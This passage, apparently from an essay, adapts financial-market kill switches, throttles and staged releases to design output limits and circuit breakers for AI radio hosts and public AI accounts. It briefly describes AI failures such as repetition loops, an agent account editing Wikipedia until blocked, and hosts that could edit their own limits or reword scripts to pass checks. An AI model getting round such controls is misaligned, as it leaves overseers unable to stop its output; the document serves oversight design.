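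The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on, so flagged orders that reached the eighth server started the old function. Power Peg used to count the shares it traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function, so the server kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete.

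In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or about 19,000 each. Knight Capital ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw shares accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight took on unwanted positions at an average rate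 of more than $2 million per second, so a connected limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately.

Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router was still trading. One attempted repair made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then started running Power Peg too. An operator who does not yet understand a fault should stop the system's output before attempting a repair.

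The cause of Knight's failure resembles that of Grok's sixteen-hour failure in July 2025, when an update brought back instructions that xAI had retired. Both companies had left something dangerous in place, assuming nothing would activate it. Knight installed its new code in stages, on a few servers a day from 27 July 2012, but the orders that used the code did not begin until 1 August. A staged release reveals a fault only if the early stages handle the kind of traffic that triggers it.

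### Limits outside the trading software

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must check orders before they get there and block any that would take it past a preset credit or capital threshold, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires these checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a broker can't simply rely on the checks in a customer's software.

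Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that the firm complied with the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A year before the disaster, Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk traded on leftover test data, and it had fixed only that desk's system. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

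The European rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out how firms must test and control their trading algorithms. Firms must cap the value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event. Both the trader in charge and someone who does not report to that trader must watch the algorithm in real time. Firms also need a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of their orders that have not yet led to a trade.

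These limits restrict how much the software can do before a person looks at it, regardless of how likely a trade is to be right. They are therefore a precedent for setting an AI broadcaster's autonomy level and output rate, but offer little help with setting its confidence threshold.

Some controls on algorithmic trading scale with potential harm. RTS 6 requires a firm to base its risk limits on factors such as its capital and experience, and to adjust them as the effect of its orders on the market changes. The same order may move the price of a thinly traded share much more than that of a heavily traded one. The rules also require larger software changes to be reviewed more thoroughly. For a company like xAI, that would mean checking a new prompt more thoroughly if it will govern every public reply rather than a few.

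### The throttle on repeated execution

Article 15 of RTS 6 also requires a *repeated automated execution throttle*. A firm must count how many times a trading strategy has run automatically. When the count reaches a limit the firm set in advance, the system must disable itself and stay off until a designated staff member switches it back on.

The throttle is the closest precedent for dealing with an AI presenter that repeats itself. Most of Power Peg's orders would have looked ordinary on their own, just as a single "Stay in the manifest" was harmless on Gemini's station. A throttle counts how often the system does the same thing, so it does not have to detect whether any single output is wrong.

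The throttle also ends the repetition, while a rate limit only slows it. A limit of three spoken items an hour would have let Grok read its sentence about "All Blues" 15 times in the five hours between the two listeners' reports, and continue afterwards. A throttle set at ten readings would have stopped it after a minute. With ten people listening, that would have meant 100 exposures instead of about 30,000 over the five hours. Because only a person can restart the system, the loop can't resume by itself an hour later.

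A throttle is a circuit breaker triggered by a count of the system's own actions. It doesn't need public complaints or engagement figures, which is an advantage for small stations with very few listeners.

Repetition is harder to count in speech than in trading. A firm's software can log exactly when it runs a strategy, but a station has to recognise reworded scripts and allow deliberate repetition. The trading rules also let a firm omit the throttle for strategies to which it does not apply, if the firm explains why in its yearly self-assessment.

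A station would also need someone to restart its AI presenter. RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their algorithms while they are sending orders, which on many exchanges means office hours. To meet the same standard, a station whose AI presenter talks all night would need someone on call the whole time, or a backup that plays music and relays official alerts until morning.

### What supervisors now expect

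The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, gives non-binding guidance on how firms should apply these controls. It followed a review of firms' controls that ESMA began after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had limits in place, but that their practices varied and were not always robust.

ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader that an order is approaching a limit but let the trader override the warning, from hard blocks, which stop the order. A trader must not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit. Nor must the trader be able to avoid the block by splitting the order into smaller ones. An AI host is in the trader's position, so if it can edit its own limits, or pass a repetition check by changing two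 words, the station has only a soft block.

Splitting an order also creates the problem that ruined Knight, because each small order may be within the limit while the total is far above what the customer asked for. ESMA therefore expects firms to compare the running total with the original order, to avoid "possible loops of the executing algorithm". Public AI accounts such as Grok's need the same kind of running total, because a fault can recur in thousands of replies that each have few readers.

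Other parts of the briefing also suit AI broadcasters. Trading firms should watch for small adjustments that add up to a large untested change, and a year of minor edits to an AI's prompt might have the same effect. Firms should also record how often each limit triggers. A firm that rents its software must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent, and a radio station that rents a model from OpenAI or Google needs the same power. ESMA also tells firms to allow for generative AI when they set their limits, because some now use it to produce the signals that ordinary trading software acts on.

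Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten firms apply the rules in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate limits on orders, and many blocked bad orders at their own gateway, before they reached an exchange. Firms also tested new algorithms with small pilot trades. But some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. The FCA relied on the firms' own assessments, a data request and meetings, so its findings are stronger evidence that limits exist than that they work well in a crisis.

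American guidance on AI agents is still general. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the report says autonomous agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking what they do and restricting which systems they can use.

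### Stopping a whole market

A firm's kill function stops only that firm's trading, while a market-wide halt stops trading in all shares. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. Neither of these halts applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The halts are meant to give people time to find out what is happening and to let buyers come forward.

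The usual objection to trading halts is that traders who expect one will rush to sell before it begins. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this theory in 1994, and others call it the *magnet effect*, because the threshold that triggers a halt seems to pull the price towards it. In a later model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, a circuit breaker narrows the range of prices over a day, but makes prices more volatile and a fall to the threshold more likely.

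China's experience seemed to confirm the theory. Its market-wide breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. The breaker closed the market that afternoon, about six minutes after trading resumed from the first pause. On 7 January the index reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of the restart, after only about a quarter of an hour of trading in all. The regulator suspended the system that night, after four trading days.

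The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, whereas the American thresholds are six and seven points apart. Anyone who still held shares after the first pause therefore had good reason to sell at once. But China's currency was also weakening that week, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so some of the selling would have happened anyway.

The American system had its main test in March 2020, when the index hit the 7% threshold on four days. It never reached 13%, although it closed more than 7% down on three of those days. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without a halt.

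Pauses in single stocks are much more common, so they allow better statistical tests. In a 2019 study of Nasdaq stocks, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. The pauses tended to break price trends and helped the market find a new price, but afterwards volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

The magnet effect depends on people who can see the threshold coming and gain by acting first. For an AI broadcaster, the equivalent is a public cap on something its users want. If X had announced that Grok would stop editing photographs after 300,000 images a day, users would have had a reason to send their requests early. A circuit breaker that limits how often a presenter may repeat a sentence gives nobody a reason to act early, so it should not have this drawback.

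A pause also takes away information. When a circuit breaker silences an AI host during an emergency, some listeners may turn to rumours or read the silence as a bad sign. The station could broadcast a prewritten notice saying why the host has stopped and where to find official warnings.

### Trading agents that run on language models

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 15 academic designs for trading systems built on large language models. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven of the designs have published code, and none of that code includes a limit on losses or position size that is enforced outside the model.

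Real accounts may still be protected despite the missing limits. The published code can't place orders by itself, and anyone who connected it to an American broker would be subject to that broker's checks under Rule 15c3-5. But those checks protect the broker's finances and the market, and may let a customer's agent lose a lot of the customer's money.

Wang and Saxena also timed *TradingAgents*, the most widely used of the designs. Its fastest configuration took a median of more than 240 seconds to reach a decision across five runs. At the average pace of Knight's fault, another four minutes would have added about 350,000 trades and $41 million in losses. An operator can't rely on such a system to detect its own malfunction and stop in time.

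To test the effect of the missing controls, Wang and Saxena gave three language models a holding of 300 shares and an invented, unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini models sold every time and a GPT model sold in 77% of cases, nearly always selling all the shares. The researchers also replayed old hoaxes, including a false 2013 report from a hacked Associated Press account that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in 28% of these cases, and when it didn't sell, it often identified the hoax. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently recalled the event instead of evaluating the claim, so a station that tests its AI host on famous hoaxes may overestimate how well the host handles new ones.

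The researchers then put agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market for one stock. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. When the agents behaved like DeepSeek, the fake headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300 or more.

This is unusually direct evidence, though only from a simulation, that the harm from one false message can grow faster than its audience. When the number of agents doubled from 400 to 800, each investor's loss also doubled, from 5.2% to 10.5% of their holdings, so the total loss quadrupled, which is an exponent of about 2 in the earlier formula. Much of this effect comes from the simulation's design, in which each additional share sold pushes the price down by at least a set amount. The critical number of agents also rose roughly in proportion to the depth of the market, so the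 risk depended on the size of the audience relative to what the market could absorb.

Wang and Saxena tried several controls. One freezes all new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall, without input from the model. Another caps each agent's holding and stops it from trading once it has lost 3%. A third makes agents ignore a headline until a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents in three situations: the fake headline, a large sale that the market could normally absorb, and a crash that begins outside the agents. The last row adds the pause that American exchanges apply to a single stock.

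| Control | Fake headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Holding and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's single-stock pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The second-source rule worked perfectly against the false headline but had no effect when the agents were reacting to prices. It also required independent sources. When the rule failed for half of the agents, for instance because one outlet had copied another, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs.

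The exchange's trading pause never started after the fake headline because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived gradually enough to lower that average too. A circuit breaker for speech could fail in the same way. Claude's use of capitals on its radio station rose over several weeks, so a program that compared each day with the day before might never have found a jump large enough to report. Comparing each day with a fixed reference, such as the station's first week, would have made the change obvious.

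The action a breaker takes when it trips is just as important. In the simulation, one rule sold an agent's shares once the agent had lost 3%. Each round of selling triggered more, and in 400 of the 450 shocks tested, the price fell by more than half. A rule that only stopped the agent from trading prevented this. The same caution applies to an AI account that responds to a suspected error by automatically posting new text in thousands of threads, because the safeguard itself causes the problem if the detector or the new text is wrong.

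Wang and Saxena conclude that the fast part of such a system should be a simple rule outside the model. A quicker model would not solve the problem, because simulated agents that decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240 sold into the fall sooner and deepened the outside crash to 35.9%. A simple rule is also harder to fool, since it acts on prices and holdings that the broker can see directly, while the model acts on text that an attacker may have written.

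In an hour with no shock, the freeze falsely halted the 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and Gemini agents, which traded more, 2.4 times. A looser threshold cut these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. The simulation is simpler than a real market, and its agents were more alike than real customers would be. When each agent worked on its own timetable, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. That result supports sending a risky message in waves, if the waves are far enough apart for someone to notice a problem.

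The argument for an outside rule also applies to radio. Asking an AI presenter whether it is stuck in a loop relies on the faulty model to interpret the question, just as Andon's encouraging messages to Claude did. A separate program can count repeats and cut the microphone without relying on the model's answer.

### Where speech differs from trading

Trades have prices, so a firm can add up its losses as they happen and stop at a fixed sum. A broadcaster can't total the harm from its messages this way. It can count the messages and the people they reach, but a wrong football score heard by a million people may do less harm than an edited photograph seen by twenty. Because a limit on exposures only measures how far a message has spread, it needs different settings for different kinds of message.

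Trading firms can also limit their positions, the shares or debts they have built up, and can usually get out of them at a cost. Knight lost $460 million getting rid of shares it had never meant to buy. An AI broadcaster's errors build up as false beliefs among its listeners, and it has no comparable way to remove them. It can issue a correction, but this misses many of the people who heard the error.

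Most completed trades stand, just as most broadcasts cannot be taken back once heard, so cancellation is a smaller difference between trading and broadcasting than it seems. The kill function in RTS 6 covers only orders that have not yet led to a trade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to set a policy for cancelling completed trades, but exchanges do so sparingly. After Knight's error, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

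The comparison points to a weakness in a simple kill switch for AI radio. Andon's agents queued songs and speech ahead of time, so material already in the queue would still have aired after the model was switched off. A station's switch has to clear the queue as well. RTS 6 requires firms to know which algorithm sent each order. A station could likewise label each script with the model and prompt that produced it, which would let it remove one presenter's items and leave the rest.

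A customer's trading order also has to pass through a broker, which has its own money at risk and a legal duty to check the order. No comparable outside party checks an AI station's output before it is broadcast, and xAI owns both Grok and the network on which it posts. Unless a law creates an outside check, the operator has to make the person who sets the limits independent of the people who want more output.

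Trading and broadcasting differ most in the harm that stopping can do. Disconnecting Knight's router when it malfunctioned would have cost the firm some business, but its customers could have traded through another broker. Listeners who depend on a local station for a chlorine warning may have no other source overnight. A trading firm can therefore use a sensitive kill switch, even one that trips too often. A broadcaster can be as strict about jokes and commentary, but a switch that also cuts off emergency warnings must trip far less readily, unless those warnings have a separate channel.

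## Designing output limits and circuit breakers

Once emergency warnings have their own route to air, an operator can set stricter limits on everything else an AI host says. These limits belong in a *gate*, a program between the model and the transmitter that has the only password for publishing. The model submits each script to the gate, which airs it, holds it or passes it to a person.

### The token bucket

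Engineers commonly build a rate limit as a *token bucket*. The bucket holds tokens up to a fixed capacity, C, and gains r tokens an hour until it is full. Each message costs one token. When a script arrives, the gate takes these steps:

1. It adds the tokens earned since the last script and discards any above C.
2. If the bucket holds at least one token, the gate removes one and airs the script.
3. If the bucket holds less than one token, the gate does not air the script.

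Suppose C is 5 and r is 10 an hour. After half an hour of music the bucket is full, so the host can speak five times in quick succession, perhaps to talk to a caller, and then about once every six minutes. Allowing these bursts suits radio but weakens the limit. In t hours the gate can let through up to C + r × t messages, so a limit of "ten an hour" allows up to 15 in the first hour of a fault.

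The operator has to choose what the gate does with a script when the bucket is empty: discard it, ask a person to approve it, or queue it until a token arrives. Queuing is risky because a report of which way the gas is drifting may air after the wind has changed. Each queued script therefore needs an expiry time, and the newest should go first. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system at X that works through its backlog newest first.

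A cap can also block an urgent message, for example if the host has used all its tokens on chat when the chlorine report comes in. To prevent this, the gate can keep a second bucket of three tokens that only warnings may use, and page a producer whenever the host uses one. Three tokens cover the first warning and two updates, and the producer can then authorise repeats until a set time. However, if a faulty model labels its jokes as warnings, three of them get through, which is 60,000 exposures at a station with 20,000 listeners. Official alerts need no tokens, since the model does not write them.

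### A budget of exposures

In a second version of the token bucket, each message uses one token for each person likely to hear it, so the bucket limits exposures instead of messages. With a refill of 200,000 tokens an hour, a station can broadcast ten messages an hour to 20,000 listeners, or four an hour to 50,000 at breakfast. At three in the morning, with 2,000 listeners, it could broadcast a hundred an hour, so it also needs a limit on messages per hour.

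Audience size usually doesn't affect the decision to publish, so there is no general reason to silence the breakfast host after four messages. The budget is better used to decide when a person should review the output, because reviews should be more frequent when more people are listening.

Suppose the budget is 500,000 exposures and refills only when a producer reviews recent scripts. If the host speaks ten times an hour, a breakfast audience of 50,000 uses up the budget in one hour, while a night audience of 2,000 takes 25 hours.

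Nobody knows a public post's audience in advance, so the gate can deduct 100 exposures from the budget when the post goes out and the rest as views arrive, letting the balance fall below zero. Most posts then use very little of the budget, and one that reaches a million people exhausts it. The popular post stays up, but the account can't add to the problem with new posts before somebody has looked. Opponents can drain the budget by sharing a harmless post widely, so an empty budget should send new posts to a person for approval instead of silencing the account.

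### The states of a circuit breaker

Unlike a token bucket, which works the same way whether or not anything is wrong, a circuit breaker responds to signs of a fault by moving between three states. The states take their names from electrical circuits, where current flows only if the circuit is closed.

| State | What goes out | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Everything the limits allow | A signal crosses its limit |
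| Open | Fallback content and official alerts | A person deals with the fault and approves a trial |
| Half-open | A few test messages, to a small audience if possible | A run of good messages closes the breaker, and one bad message opens it again |

Software engineers use the same pattern to stop a program from calling a failed server. Their breakers usually move from open to half-open on a timer, because an overloaded server often recovers if left alone. A language model that is copying its own catchphrases will not recover that way, because the catchphrases are still in its conversation history. Somebody has to trim the history or restore an earlier prompt before the trial.

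The signals that trip a breaker can come from the scripts, such as a repetition detector's score or a run of scripts that a filter has rejected, or from outside, such as listeners' complaints or a conflict with the fire service's feed. A limit on complaints has to allow for the size of the audience. Suppose one listener in 10,000 complains in any ten minutes even when nothing is wrong. A breaker that trips at five complaints in that time would almost never trip falsely with 2,000 listeners, but would do so about eight times a day with 20,000 and constantly with 200,000. Using complaints per listener solves this, although a small station also needs a minimum number of complaints so that one person can't take the host off the air.

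The fallback must not depend on the faulty model. A radio station can use a separate music player and a recorded notice, and a chatbot can return to its previous version, as ChatGPT did after an update made it too flattering. Separate breakers for callers, jokes and news let the operator stop one kind of output and keep the others.

The model must have no way to reset the breaker. At a small station, the producer on duty can reset it after writing down what went wrong. At a large one, a second person should agree, preferably someone whose job does not depend on audience figures.

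### Outside the model, listening to the broadcast

Writing the limits into the model's prompt is easier than building a gate, but a prompt only makes the desired behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's production models do not yet fully follow its published rules. Training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach something else, and some unusual situations "only show up at scale".

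Rare faults appear more often as use grows. A fault that occurs in one message in a million would take, on average, more than five years to appear at a station that airs 500 messages a day. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent one message a week, the same fault would appear about 1,200 times a week. OpenAI therefore treats the model's behaviour as one of several safety layers, alongside monitoring and enforcement in the product.

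A breaker should also check what aired, which may differ from what the model wrote. A speech program may read "15" as "50", or an old queue may still be playing after the host has stopped. A monitor can receive the station as a listener does, transcribe it, and compare the transcript with the scripts the gate approved. It would catch both faults, as well as a feed that bypasses the gate, as LBC's FM service once bypassed its broadcast delay. The monitor can act only after a fault has aired, so the gate still has to check scripts beforehand.

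### Limits on coding agents and Wikipedia bots

GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a gate of this kind for AI agents that work on software projects. The agents can only read. To post a comment or start another agent, an agent submits a request to a separate system that validates, records and counts it.

By default, GitHub lets an agent start only one other agent. It gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. The tenth round alone would add 59,049 agents, compared with one under the default cap. A project can raise the cap, but it can't turn off a ten-second delay between assignments. To prevent loops, comments that agents post also don't trigger further workflows. A public AI account could similarly ignore posts from other bots, so that two of them can't keep answering each other indefinitely.

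GitHub publishes no figures on how often these limits stop a fault. A broadcaster would be unwise to copy one default, which exempts everyone with permission to change the project from the cap on how often a person may start a workflow. An employee with that kind of access made the unreviewed prompt edit at xAI in May 2025.

Wikipedia's bot policy relies more on people. An operator must get approval for each task a bot performs, usually after a short, supervised trial, and a completely new task normally needs a new request. By custom, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. Under the policy, operators should run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for people to review the edits. Bots may revert vandalism faster than they rename categories, so the limit depends on how much harm a delay would do.

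Many bots have a stop button on their user page, and if that fails, an administrator can block the account. The operator has to repair any damage. Bots with administrators' powers face closer monitoring, including after every code update, because they can do more harm.

The policy also restricts what bots may do, regardless of speed. For example, unsupervised bots generally may not correct spelling, because the right correction depends on context and nobody can foresee every exception. By that standard, an AI host that comments on the news would need supervision for nearly everything it said. But a broadcaster should not copy the limit of 20 edits a minute. That rate allows 28,800 edits a day, which is tolerable only because anyone can undo an edit, whereas a broadcaster can't undo speech.

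Approval also restrains only the operators who apply for it. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts how, in March 2026, an AI agent's account began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting, and created several new ones. Wikipedia blocked the account, a measure that works without the bot's cooperation.

### Quotas that depend on ratings

X bases an AI system's output rate on its track record. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose Community Notes. A new program must first write 50 test notes, of which at least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must pass an automated check for abuse. Another check predicts whether people will find the notes helpful. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 later published notes for volunteers to rate.

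After that, the daily quota depends on the *hit rate*, which is the number of notes that volunteers rated helpful minus the number they rated unhelpful, as a share of all the notes counted. The formula that Miller and colleagues published allows 15 notes a day at a hit rate of 5%, 50 at 10%, 200 at 15%, and the maximum of 500 at 20% or more. An established account also can't exceed five times its recent daily average, so one that has been writing 20 notes a day can write at most 100.

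A rule that Miller and colleagues call a "killswitch" cuts an account to two notes a day if eight of its last ten verdicts are unhelpful. In the terms used above, this is a half-open breaker and not a kill switch, since the program can use those two notes to show that it has recovered. Recovery would be slow because only about a fifth of AI notes had received a verdict in the data behind R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. At two notes a day, an account would wait two or three days for each verdict.

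Verdicts also take a median of six hours. At the maximum quota, an account publishes about 125 notes in that time. The delay does limited damage because only volunteers see a note until their ratings clear it for display, and most notes are never cleared.

The largest AI writer, run by X's own Community Notes team, adds a circuit breaker for each note. Once a note has three ratings, a simple statistical model checks them every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail. The check uses only readers' ratings, so it doesn't depend on the language model's evaluation of its own notes. Deleted notes still count against the quota, which discourages publishing everything and deleting the failures.

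The results are good. From September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes to the public and 8.9% of human ones, according to the R Street Institute. AI output grew from 93 notes in the first month to 8,109 in February, and X displayed between 17.5% and 20.2% of them each month from October to February. The share fell to 14.4% in March, probably because many of that month's notes were still waiting for ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months. Volunteers rated 1.12% of its 1,614 notes unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of human notes on the same posts.

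These figures are what we would expect if the quota worked, but they can't show how much of the quality is due to it, because nobody ran AI writers without a quota for comparison and Li and Bakker's program had its own filters. The quota did limit at least one developer. In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung explains that his bot could post only so often because it had not yet written many good notes, and that he had tightened its filters after it wrote too many mediocre ones.

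A quota based on ratings also rewards easy subjects. X displayed 22.2% of AI notes on celebrities and entertainment but only 15.8% on politics. If those were two programs' hit rates, the formula would allow the celebrity program 500 notes a day and the political one about 250. Mahadevan runs a bot that covers only American politics and expects its rating to be low for that reason (*Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*). A station that set its host's quota by listener ratings would likewise penalize the host for reporting unwelcome news.

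The quota applies to each account, so an operator can get round it by using several. In June 2026, X's own writer submitted about 1,400 notes a day, nearly three times the maximum for one account. Its team openly runs it on several accounts to test new features without disturbing the main system, which X permits. The cap of 500 therefore does not limit how many notes one operator can add to the site, or how many can share one model's error. According to Indicator, eight bots were writing half of all Community Notes in 2026. A cap meant to contain shared errors has to apply to the operator, with one quota for all of its accounts.

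### What WhatsApp's forwarding cap slowed

WhatsApp limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. It began testing this cap in 2018, setting it at five chats in India, and after six months reported a significant fall in forwarded messages. According to Gadgets 360, forwarding fell 25% worldwide under the five-chat cap. In April 2020 WhatsApp lowered the cap to one chat for messages that had already been forwarded many times. It then reported a 70% drop in such messages, according to The Star's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020).

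Both figures come from the company, and the 70% probably overstates the effect. Users can copy the text and paste it into other chats. Fact-checkers in Brazil told Poynter (2018) that people were saving pictures to their phones and sending them as new, which removed the "forwarded" label. Messages spread in these ways still reach people but aren't counted as forwards. The figures also include true messages and harmless jokes.

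In 2019, outside researchers Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues used data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia to simulate how forwarding limits affect the spread of messages. They found that the limits delayed messages considerably but did not stop the most contagious ones. If each copy of a message leads to four more, the fifth step alone produces more than 1,000 copies. If a cap halves the four to two, it takes ten steps to reach that number. The message still spreads, but people have twice as long to correct it. The cap stops a message only if each copy leads to fewer than one new copy on average.

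Slowing an AI broadcaster's output helps only if someone uses the extra time to check it, because otherwise the same error reaches the same people later.

### Staged release and the CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software, including those at airlines, hospitals and broadcasters. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Staff had to repair many of the others by hand.

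CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the program itself, but the faulty update was a small data file describing new threats. The company sent such files to everyone at once after an automated check, and a bug in the check let this one through. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the crashes would have been obvious enough to stop the release. The company later began releasing these files in stages too.

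It had a reason for rushing earlier, since a computer without the latest file may be open to a new attack. An operator facing the same conflict can shorten the stages instead of skipping them. Ten minutes with 1% of users would have been ample time to detect a fault that crashes computers immediately.

AI operators also have files that seem too minor to update in stages, such as a prompt, a list of news sources or a rule for choosing songs. Changes of this kind caused the faults in Grok in 2025. A streaming station can send a new prompt to a tenth of its listeners for a day while a person or a detector checks the results. In a sample of 500 messages, a fault that affects one message in 100 is almost certain to appear, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing.

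A trial's length matters as much as its size. Gemini first used its catchphrase three weeks after that version went on air, so the version would have passed a one-day trial.

### Tiered breakers and scopes of autonomy

Operators are reluctant to use a circuit breaker that can only stop everything. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes graded breakers for future markets in which AI agents trade services with one another. The breakers would monitor for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of computing power.

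The mildest response would raise the cost of each transaction or limit how often particular agents can act. The strongest would pause all nonessential activity. Someone would analyze each halt, and full operation would resume only after they had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an agent adding material to a shared database pay a fee that rises with the material's similarity to what is already there. To limit repetition by a presenter, a station's gate could likewise deduct five tokens from the bucket described earlier when a script nearly matches a recent one. Grok could then have read its "All Blues" sentence about twice an hour instead of 600 times. The researchers note that redundancy is sometimes desirable, as it would be for an evacuation notice.

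They also want each agent, including agents that other agents create, to have a permanent identity tied to a verified legal owner. This would close the loophole of splitting one operation into many accounts. The whole scheme is a proposal, and they report no tests of it. They warn that a highly capable system might produce more requests than people could realistically check.

OpenAI's Model Spec says that before a long task, an agent and its user should agree on a *scope of autonomy* that defines what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The scope must include a shutdown timer. When it expires, the agent does nothing until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same scope and obey the same orders to stop. Within the scope, the agent should prefer actions it can easily reverse, and do a trial run before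 taking one it can't.

OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can enforce, with fields for permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost. None of these fields limits audience size, but a broadcaster could add one for the maximum number of exposures. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they may get into the habit of approving everything. For example, a producer who had to approve every song introduction would soon approve them without reading them.

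### A station with 20,000 listeners

Consider a streaming station whose AI host airs 500 messages a day, or about 21 an hour, to an average of 20,000 listeners. If a fault affects every message for 30 minutes, the exposure before stop is

(500 / 24) × 0.5 × 20,000 ≈ 208,000.

The table shows how much three changes would reduce this, separately and together.

| Design | Messages an hour | Listeners per message | Minutes to halt | Exposures |
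|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 21 | 20,000 | 30 | 208,000 |
| Rate limit | 10 | 20,000 | 30 | 100,000 |
| Faster detection | 21 | 20,000 | 5 | 35,000 |
| Smaller first audience | 21 | 2,000 | 30 | 21,000 |
| All three | 10 | 2,000 | 5 | 2,000 |

The last figure is one message to 2,000 people. Multiplying the terms gives slightly less, but a monitor can't detect a fault until at least one faulty message has aired.

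The rate limit helps the least and restricts normal operation the most. This fault runs at the host's normal speed, so the limit helps only by making the host talk half as much every day. The table also assumes evenly spaced messages. A token bucket with five saved tokens could let ten messages air in the half-hour, removing nearly all of the benefit. It would be better to set the limit somewhat above the normal rate, at perhaps 30 messages an hour, so that it stops runaway output without affecting ordinary days.

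Faster detection doesn't disrupt normal programming as long as the breaker rarely trips by mistake. The smaller first audience is most useful when the operator changes something, because the station can't keep nine-tenths of its listeners on an older version forever. A small audience may also take longer to notice a fault. If one listener in 1,000 reports an error within ten minutes, 20,000 listeners send 20 reports and 2,000 send two. Even so, the fault would have to run for five hours in the smaller group to reach 208,000 exposures.

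Suppose that 40 of the 500 daily messages are news stories and the rest are song introductions and chat. On the earlier assumptions, a $20 check saves 0.8 cents per listener, or $160 for each story at this station. Checking all 40 would take about 20 hours of work a day and cost $800, but prevent $6,400 of harm. A mistake in a song introduction might cost each listener a tenth of a cent instead of 50 cents. Checking an introduction would save only 32 cents and still cost $20, so the host can introduce songs without approval.

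These sums suggest the following autonomy levels. The 2,500 boundary comes from the cost of a check, while the 100,000 boundary is a judgment call.

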